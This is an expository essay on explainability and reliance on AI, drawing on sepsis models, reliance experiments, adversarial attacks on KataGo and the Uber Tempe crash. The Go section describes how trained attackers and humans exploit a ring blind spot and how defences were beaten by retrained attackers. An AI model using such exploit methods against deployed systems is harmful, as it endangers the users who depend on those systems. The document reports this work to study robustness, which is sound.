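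The test also has to match the task and the patients. Epic's early figures were for a different task from the one hospitals had in mind. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Even a good model can fail if a hospital copies another hospital's settings. At MetroHealth, a threshold of 35 catches 60% of sepsis cases, but Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch the same share and would miss many more cases at 35.

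Widespread use is poor evidence that a system is reliable unless somebody has measured its results. Durán and Jongsma are right to count a system's history as evidence, but hundreds of hospitals had installed Epic's first version before the Michigan study, and their confidence in it did not show that it was reliable. Hospitals can also keep using a system after a study finds bad results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

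Hospitals therefore need to keep testing a system after they install it, as London recommends, and this is harder than testing it beforehand. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that an alert could also wrongly look correct, because their definition of sepsis required that doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the alert may have prompted those orders. They were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. Software updates and new equipment can also mean that the system in use is no longer the one researchers tested.

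### Could a less accurate system do patients more good?

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) respond to London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. They accept that the history of aspirin and lithium makes it hard to argue for banning opaque systems. But they argue that this doesn't mean doctors should choose an opaque system over an interpretable one that is almost as accurate.

Hatherley and colleagues mainly argue that a program's accuracy benefits patients only if doctors act on its results. Experts often reject a program's advice even when following it would give better results, and they are more likely to do so if the program seems opaque. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opaque program detects 90 of every 100 cases of a disease and doctors act on 60% of its correct warnings. Then 54 patients get treatment. A readable program that detects only 80 cases would get 68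 patients treated if doctors acted on 85% of its correct warnings. Hatherley and colleagues add that designers have to take this reluctance into account even if it is only a prejudice, because a program can't help patients if doctors ignore it.

They also argue that the reluctance can be reasonable. In one set of interviews they cite, some pathologists wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge themselves. For that purpose, understanding why the program picked an area may be more useful than a slight gain in accuracy.

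The argument holds only if readable systems make doctors better at deciding which advice to follow. If doctors simply become more willing to follow all of it, they will accept more errors too. In some experiments, faulty models have misled clinicians who saw explanations. MASAI also shows that doctors can use an opaque system well, since its radiologists had no account of how the software reached its scores and AI-supported screening still found more cancers. But the trial compared AI support with no AI, so it can't show whether a readable program would have done better or worse.

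London and Hatherley's team disagree less than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. London would accept a less accurate system given concrete assurance that it benefits patients in some other way, and also wants trials that measure patient outcomes. Hatherley's team gives reasons to expect such a benefit from readable systems but cites no trial that measured one. Researchers could test this directly by giving some doctors the more accurate opaque program and others the readable one, then comparing how their patients fared.

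## Whether explanations help people catch a system's errors

Hatherley and colleagues expect readable systems to make doctors better at deciding which advice to follow. Researchers have often tested that idea, in medicine and elsewhere, by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they notice. In most of these experiments explanations made little difference, and in some they made people worse at noticing the errors.

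### Pricing flats with a model people could read

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate the selling prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. Some people saw the model's workings and others saw only its output. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, which made four versions. The four versions gave the same estimate for nearly every flat when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model looked.

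The version with two facts worked like this:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model predicts a price of $840,000 for a 750-square-foot flat with one bathroom. Everyone could see all eight facts about each flat, including those the model ignored.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, 252 of whom had no model. After ten practice flats, the others went through twelve more, each time guessing what the model would predict, seeing its prediction and then giving their own estimate of the price. The last two flats had unusual combinations of bedrooms and bathrooms. One was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's formula gives it a price of $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 if it had one bathroom. Hardly anyone would pay $700,000 for two more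 bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat, so a careful participant should estimate a price well below the model's.

People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its output (p < 0.001). But on the ordinary flats, they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its workings hidden (p = 0.5). On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

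People who saw the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom flat than people who didn't (p = 0.003). The result for the two-bathroom flat was less clear. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price, but those who saw the workings estimated the real price less accurately. People who had no model estimated that flat's price most accurately.

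The other three experiments looked for the cause.

| Experiment | Participants | Procedure | Effect of seeing the workings on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | People first guessed the model's output | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices divided by ten | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw any model | No significant difference |
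| 4, no warning | 397 | Nobody guessed the model's output | Worse |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd layout | No significant difference |

One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's output still on the screen. Those who could read the two-fact formula guessed, correctly, that the model's price would be very high, while those who couldn't tended to assume that the model would adjust for the odd layout and guessed too low. Their misunderstanding of the model left a lower number on the screen, which made their own estimates more accurate. But the effect returned in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed the model's output, so anchoring can't be the whole cause.

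Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that seeing the formula also overloaded people, who then overlooked the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, a warning to take the layout into account improved everyone's estimates and removed the significant difference between the groups. This fits their suggestion but doesn't prove it, because the warning would help people the formula had reassured as much as people it had distracted. Someone reassured by reading that each bathroom adds $350,000 can check that the sum is right and forget to ask whether a third bathroom is worth that much.

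Other evidence suggests that too much detail hurts. In the first two experiments, people who saw all the workings of the eight-fact model did worst at predicting its output and at pricing ordinary flats. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people work out the outputs of supposedly readable models and found that accuracy fell as the number of operations grew.

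The researchers had read the model, noticed the large weight on bathrooms, and designed flats to exploit this weakness. Participants who could see the same weight were worse than others at spotting the resulting error. Like the researchers, the pneumonia team was inspecting a model for oddities rather than using it on one patient after another. Reading a model may therefore help the people who audit it more than the people who use it every day. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives another example from auditing. Closer inspection of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care showed that it treated a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death.

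### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals might catch errors better than members of the public did when pricing flats, especially if the explanation makes the error obvious. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states.

According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had no help with the first two cases. For the next six they saw an AI model's ratings, and 226 of the clinicians also saw an explanation. (The ninth case came with advice from an imaginary colleague.)

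The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray that marks the areas the model relied on. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the researchers trained some of the models to be biased. One rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density.

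Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Adding the reported changes to that baseline gives the following accuracies.

| | Model's rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The heatmaps restored only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased models, and Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. The biased models mostly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that the patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong areas and to disregard the models.

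The heatmaps weren't much use, though unlike the flat buyers' formula, they did no measurable harm. A heatmap shows which part of an image a model used but not what information it took from that part, so a clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to work out that the model is using bone density to estimate age. Even then, the clinician doesn't know whether the patient has pneumonia, since many people over 80 do, and must make the diagnosis unaided. The study was an online survey, and a clinician with a real patient might look harder or have less time to look.

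### When checking is cheaper than solving

A more useful explanation would let a person check the system's answer without solving the problem. Suppose a program picks exit C as the way out of a large maze and draws its route. Anyone can trace the line, and if it reaches C without crossing a wall, C is right, no matter how the program found it. If the line crosses a wall, the person has to solve the maze.

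Let *s* be the time it takes to solve a maze, *k* the time it takes to check a drawn route, and *a* the share of mazes the program gets right. Someone who checks every route and solves the maze whenever the check fails spends, on average, *k* + (1 − *a*)*s* per maze. This is less than *s* only if

*k* < *a* × *s*

With a program that is right 80% of the time, checking saves time if it takes less than 80% as long as solving. If a large maze takes three minutes to solve and 20 seconds to check, then ten mazes take 30 minutes to solve and a little over nine to check and correct. If a small maze takes ten seconds to solve and eight to check, the route saves nothing. (The times are invented.)

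In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this reasoning with 731 people and a simulated AI system that was right on 80% of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and when the system chose the wrong one, the route drawn to explain its answer crossed a wall. In the first study, showing the route reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in those of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25.

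The form of the explanation mattered too. In the second study, some people got the route in words ("left, up, right" and so on). This contained the same information as a drawn route but took much longer to check, because they had to match it to the maze step by step. They over-relied more than people who saw the drawn route, and about as much as people who got no explanation.

In a third, exploratory study, the line turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and the design isn't realistic, because a program that could detect the crossing could have rejected the route itself. But the result suggests that people don't follow advice they know to be wrong. In the fourth study, a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent led people to check more and reduced over-reliance.

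Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make, not just a fixed bias. This could explain why the heatmaps failed. Checking whether a heatmap supports a diagnosis requires reading the X-ray, which is much of the work of making the diagnosis.

### How many explanations allow a check?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help a person and a system do better together than either does alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the system's answer. It lists 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation allowed a check, the team beat both the person alone and the system alone. The team did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

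This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were known. Explanations also vary in how far they allow a check, so the sorting of doubtful cases is open to judgement.

Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they help a reader catch an error. Fok and Weld compare two programs that both highlight text. One answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopedia. The other calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. The encyclopedia sentence proves the first answer. The praise is a real reason for the second answer, which is wrong, and a reader who looks only at the highlighted words will probably agree with it.

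Whether an explanation helps also depends on the question. If the task were to find the nearest of three exits, drawing one route would hardly help, because a person would still have to find the other two routes. Fok and Weld predict that drawing all three would help, though nobody had tested this.

The explanations that pass this test are closer to justifications, since a drawn route supports the answer whether or not the program found it that way. Fok and Weld therefore consider it more important that people can check an explanation than that it is faithful, but they limit this claim to people deciding individual cases. Someone who wants to find and repair a fault in the program needs to know what drove its output, and a correct route made up afterwards would not show that.

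### Decisions that nobody can check in advance

No explanation can prove today that a borrower will repay a loan next year. Fok and Weld point out that this is a problem for the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the system turns out to be right. Suppose the program predicts that two applicants with identical files will both repay, but one defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have overridden that prediction and followed the other, although the officer had no way to tell the two cases apart.

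They prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the system in cases where it is more likely than the person to be right. This seems a fairer way to judge an officer, but it's harder to measure because researchers have to estimate who was more likely to be right. The usual definition still works well for counting errors over many decisions.

Where people can't check an answer, it may help to tell them how often the system is wrong about similar cases. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 participants to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from a random forest that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a decision tree on the forest's mistakes and used it to sort the people being judged into groups. Some participants saw the forest's accuracy for similar people next to each prediction. Others saw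 its confidence in that prediction, its overall accuracy, or only the prediction.

People who got any information about the forest's performance did better than those who got none. Both the confidence figures and the accuracy for similar people helped participants tell when to trust a prediction, and the second seemed to help slightly more. This is encouraging because the figures were far from perfect. The researchers had chosen cases for the main task so that the figure was misleadingly high for half of the forest's mistakes. Like the warning about odd flats, the information showed people when to be careful without showing them how the model worked.

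### A system's accuracy and the accuracy of decisions

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman uses findings like these against the view, held by London and by Durán and Jongsma, that accuracy is what matters. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes count. But in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and a more accurate system won't help if that person ignores it, as Hatherley and colleagues also argue. Buijsman adds that it can even lead to worse decisions if people stop paying attention. (Buijsman also endorses the arguments from self-advocacy and legitimacy.)

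One of Buijsman's examples of under-reliance is a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues on spotting fake hotel reviews. Participants gave an answer, saw the output of a system that was 86% accurate and could then change their answer. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Buijsman reports that people were right 55.5% of the time without the system and 53.9% with it.

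The second of those figures is hard to reconcile with the 72%. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the system's, the system would be right in about five out of six disagreements. Someone who deferred to the system in a random 28% of disagreements would end up with about 64% accuracy. To do worse than before, people would have had to defer almost only when the system was wrong. The 72% is therefore better evidence of under-reliance than the apparent fall in accuracy.

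In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters who had an aid with 85% accuracy did worse than those whose aid had 75% accuracy. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests that they over-relied on the better aid and became less careful. Experienced recruiters did better than others with the weaker aid but worse with the stronger one, perhaps because they kept relying on their own judgement.

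Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't reliably fix this. Buijsman cites a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people who were told a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time. Behzad and colleagues' more encouraging result may be due to the feedback their participants got after every decision.

These experiments support Buijsman's claim that a system's accuracy differs from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. They don't show that explanations would remove this difference, because Dell'Acqua varied the aid's accuracy, not the quality of its explanations. A recruiter who has stopped looking closely at candidates may not read explanations either.

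### Advice and explanations from chatbots

Language models can write a readable explanation for almost any answer. Buijsman describes a 2024 experiment by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and others explanations too. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, even after its accuracy dropped. The more they had relied on it while it was accurate, the worse they did overall.

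A reasoning puzzle is a favourable case, because a reader can follow the steps of a written solution and notice one that doesn't hold. Business advice is harder to check. In a 2023 study that Buijsman also cites, 758 consultants worked on tasks with or without GPT-4, a language model. On a business problem where the model lacked some of the context, the answers of consultants who used it were 23% worse than those of consultants working alone. A short training session in using the model made the drop larger, at 29% compared with 16% for consultants who had the model but no training.

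Chatbots in 2026 make fewer mistakes on such tasks than GPT-4 did. This should improve results overall, but if Dell'Acqua is right about the recruiters, people will be less alert to the mistakes that remain. And as chatbots take on problems their users couldn't solve, fewer users will be able to follow the steps of a written solution.

### Do explanations fail because people don't understand them?

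In the many experiments where explanations failed, people typically saw which factors had most influenced an output, or what change to the input would have altered it. They usually became no better at predicting the system's outputs. Most philosophical accounts hold that someone who grasps an explanation can predict the thing it explains. Buijsman therefore infers that these methods never gave people real understanding, and that we can learn little from the experiments about what understanding would do.

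The flat experiments test this reply, because people who saw the two-fact formula predicted the model's outputs better than anyone else. By Buijsman's own measure, they understood the model best. Yet they corrected its large mistake less well than people who couldn't see the formula. When the researchers changed the procedure or added a warning, people who saw the formula no longer did worse, but they didn't do significantly better either.

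Buijsman could answer that calculating the formula's output takes little understanding. Someone who really understood the formula would see that it ignores the relation between bathrooms and bedrooms, and would know to distrust it for a flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom. This is plausible, and the researchers themselves knew this about the formula. But it means that predicting outputs is not a good test of understanding, and the argument that earlier methods gave people no understanding relied on that test.

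In the maze experiments, people who saw the drawn route caught more errors without learning anything about how the program searched for routes. Understanding how a system works therefore seems neither enough to catch its errors in individual cases nor always necessary. Buijsman partly accepts this, since the paper cites the maze study as evidence that explanations help when they make the system easier to check. It also cites a 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues, in which partial explanations reduced over-reliance and improved performance.

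One set of experiments on apartment prices, with members of the public and a simple formula, can't refute the claim in general. A better test would teach people a model's weaknesses, confirm that they had learned them, and then count the errors they caught.

### Which jobs suit an opaque system?

Under Buijsman's proposal, hospitals and companies could keep using opaque systems, but a system should do a different job from the person who makes the decision, so that the person can explain the decision without mentioning the system. The person should not be left to approve or reject the system's answer to the same question.

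Buijsman gives three examples:

- A sepsis system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results that doctors already know how to interpret.
- In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently. If either flagged it, the woman went for further tests.
- A health insurer's system pays the claims it scores highly. An employee examines all the others without seeing any AI advice, so a person can explain every rejection.

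In MASAI, by contrast, the radiologists did see the software's output, and screening still improved. Buijsman accepts that there is no outcome-based objection to an opaque system that leads to better decisions in practice. The proposal is therefore best read as a default for systems that nobody has tested together with their users.

These arrangements reduce over-reliance but leave some errors unchecked. If the sepsis system fails to suggest the right test, the doctor may never order it, and the tests that were done will seem to support the diagnosis well. The insurer's employees never see the claims the system wrongly pays, so only the company's regular spot checks can reveal them. An employee who knows the system declined to pay a claim may also be suspicious of the claim from the start. The insurer could test for this by mixing in some claims the system had scored highly and seeing how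 many the employees reject.

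## How a flaw in superhuman Go programs was found and resisted repair

Spot checks and clinical trials find errors only in the cases they happen to include. Go programs have played far more games than any medical system has had patients. Yet for about three years, nobody who used KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, discovered that a mediocre opponent could beat it almost every time.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are called its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

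### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. It learned to do this by playing against itself.

The search explores possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit. On KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move with the highest score:

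score = *V* + *α* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*V* is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions examined so far after the move, and *P* is the network's probability for the move. *N* is the number of positions examined after all the available moves, *n* is the number examined after this move, and *α* is a constant. Suppose *α* is 1 and the search has examined 80 positions after move A and 20 after move B. If A has *V* = 0.60 and *P* = 0.5, it scores 0.66. If B has *V* = 0.55 and *P* = 0.3, it scores 0.69, so the search examines B next even though A seems better so far. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

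Users can print out the continuations KataGo examined and its ratings of them, but no one can read from the network why it gave a position a 99% chance of winning. In the 2022 version, each of about 40 layers represented the board as more than 90,000 unlabelled numbers.

KataGo is extremely strong. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but he had a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move, the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*.

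### A program trained only to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The second program could submit any position to KataGo's network and use the output, but it could not see the network's internal values.

The attacker first learned to win by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search would pass while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of these games. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

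They trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and it found a much more serious flaw. It also beat the original, unpatched version:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so more search is not a practical fix.

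The attacker plays badly, earning a beginner's ranking over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. It beats KataGo by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then gradually encircles the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. When the attacker fills the ring's last liberty, it captures the whole ring and takes a decisive lead.

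In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

People can use the trap too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's game records. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot available on the server, and also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. Players have since used the trap against several other leading Go programs.

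### Why years of winning had not revealed it

A program's loss rate from a flaw like this depends on how often the dangerous position arises:

loss rate from the flaw = *r* × *q*

Here *r* is the share of games that contain an encircled ring, and *q* is the share of those games that the program loses because of it. Suppose such rings arise in one game in 10,000 (an invented figure for *r*) and KataGo loses 97% of those games. It would then lose about one game in 10,300 because of the flaw, too rarely for anyone to notice. An opponent who can create a ring in every game raises the loss rate to 97% without changing the program.

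More games of the usual kind don't solve this. KataGo's training site lists more than 95 million training games since November 2020, but in self-play the opponent has the same blind spot. Enthusiasts and professionals had also used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them. KataGo's long record could not replace robustness analysis, which is another of Durán and Jongsma's kinds of evidence.

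### What researchers know about the cause

The ring shape is part of the cause. In one position from a real game, Wang and colleagues broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This did not affect the best moves or the safety of any group, and it changed the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo rated the two positions very differently.

Wu hypothesizes that information passes through the network as if travelling around the ring, and that the network cannot detect when the information has come full circle. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. This fits the games, but nobody has confirmed it. Wang and colleagues found a few parts of the network that respond strongly to rings, though the error may begin in earlier layers.

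Another possible cause was the type of network. The affected programs whose design is public all use convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of the board and might therefore misjudge a large ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant points directly. It played at about the level of top professionals, but an attacker tuned against it won 78% of games with the same kind of trap. They concluded that convolution was not the cause and that self-play training was a likely remaining candidate.

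The flaw may not require self-play either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained networks on a million games between strong human players. Their convolutional network still had a 70% "attack probability" on 24 recorded games from Wang and colleagues' attacker. Strong human players seldom create encircled rings, so a lack of varied examples could explain the flaw in both self-play and human-game training, though this is a guess. The human-trained networks were also much weaker players than KataGo.

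### Retraining and redesigning the network

Doctors could repair the pneumonia model by changing one weight, but nobody knows of a weight in KataGo that could be changed to remove the ring error. Wu instead spent hours choosing ring positions by hand, and from December 2022 about 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from them. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits per move.

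Tseng and colleagues tested later versions from this retraining, along with two defences of their own, the transformer and a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The table gives the win rates of new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
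|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, December 2023 version | Ring | – | 65% | 27% |
| Retraining, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 91% | – | – |
| Retraining, May 2024 version | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Long ring with many stones open to capture | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer | Ring on a crowded board | – | – | 78% |

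The "gift" is a different flaw. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then cannot capture one back because that would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid.

The defences made attacks harder, and KataGo usually beat the attackers it had trained against. But the new attackers of KataGo's official retrained versions needed only 6% to 13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The nine-round defence also seems to have reduced KataGo's ordinary playing strength somewhat, since the undefended 2022 version won 66% of games against the defended one at 4,096 visits.

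To a person, the different rings pose nearly the same problem, solved the same way, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. A teacher can explain this to a novice in a sentence, and that explanation corrects the flaw in a human player more thoroughly than months of retraining did in KataGo. The program had to learn from examples, and what it learned didn't carry over reliably to rings of other shapes and sizes.

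Ju and colleagues had some success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It lowered the attack probability on the 24 recorded games from 70% to 24%. However, those games came from an existing attacker, and a new one trained against their network might do better. Outside Go, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 attackers and found that the most effective attackers differed greatly between defences, so each defence needs to be tested against attackers tuned to it.

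These win rates apply only to the versions tested. The newest KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo's site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026. Greater strength alone is little reason to think the new networks are safe from such attacks, since KataGo was already far stronger than the attackers that beat it in 2022.

Researchers are also trying to make Go programs explain their moves. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) presents a language model that plays Go and comments on it. Strong amateurs judged 96.5% of its move predictions accurate but only 55.6% of its explanations correct. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) examines AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It identifies three properties that the board has after this move but not after the three moves KataGo ranks highest. A player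 could learn from these properties what the move achieves, but they are not necessarily why AlphaGo chose it, so such explanations may not help diagnose the ring error.

### When does such a flaw matter?

People who use KataGo to review their own games have little reason to stop, because their opponents are not building rings to defeat the program and its advice in ordinary positions is better than any human teacher's. Researchers also still use it as a standard. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position using KataGo's estimates of who controls each point.

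A flaw like this matters much more when other people gain from the program's mistakes. Some applicants to a bank's loan program would enter whatever details got a bad loan approved, and if one finds a weakness, others can exploit it too. Training the ring attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, but Pelrine needed only its game records to learn the trick. Keeping a program secret offers limited protection, because players have also used the ring trap against FineArt, a closed program.

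Patients don't normally try to defeat a program that reads their mammograms, so hospitals have less reason to fear this kind of attack. But they still face the problem of rare cases, because a new scanner or a different group of patients can make a once-rare input common.

Similar weaknesses exist in at least one other game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests on a fighting game in which a program trained as an attacker eventually won more than half its games against every program tested. Programs trained against varied opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained as a single player, but people could still beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and then landing a well-timed low kick.

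Even an amateur can save a ring, but a human supervisor may not know when to step in. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness, which a system fails if an all-knowing observer could choose moments when a person of ordinary skill would reliably make substantially better decisions. All the Go programs they tested fail. A real supervisor has no such observer, and would see KataGo showing a 99% chance of winning while the ring was in danger. However, a supervisor who has heard of the trap can watch the board for rings without understanding anything about the network.

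## How investigators traced errors in driverless cars

A supervisor in a driverless car may have only seconds to notice a hazard. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, used the car's own records to reconstruct the last ten seconds before the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

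### The last seconds in Tempe

Uber's software first detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its label, such as following a traffic lane. Finally, a planner set the car's speed and steering to avoid the predicted paths.

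Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. The timeline shows how the software applied these two rules to a woman walking across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | – | – | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects the woman; car at 44 mph |
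| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | – |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating | – |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | – |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her no longer possible; braking delay begins |
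| 1.0 | – | – | Operator looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator starts to steer; car at 39 mph |

A few successive positions would have shown that the woman was crossing the road, but the software started again each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for a new prediction, the software assumed she was travelling along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would.

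Uber deliberately built in the braking delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Afterwards, the car would brake if it could still avoid a collision within set limits on braking. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe.

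The braking limits allowed a deceleration of 7 m/s², building up by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so the car would need about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. It was about 48 metres from the point of impact when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, so a correct prediction then might have let it stop just in time. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away. Police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to act, so even without the delay the car would probably still have hit her, but at much less than 39 mph.

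The operator had been looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A camera showed that she looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It said the contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

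Uber's test cars each carried two people until the autumn before the crash. The cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. As with KataGo's years of wins, a long record on familiar cases was little evidence of how the system would handle a rare one.

### Diagnosis and repair from the car's records

Because the software recorded the output of each stage, investigators could trace where the error arose. The sensors had detected the woman in time, but the software kept changing how it labeled her. The prediction stage discarded the positions that would have shown where she was going, and the emergency rule then used up most of the remaining time. Knowing these causes made it possible to identify a repair for each.

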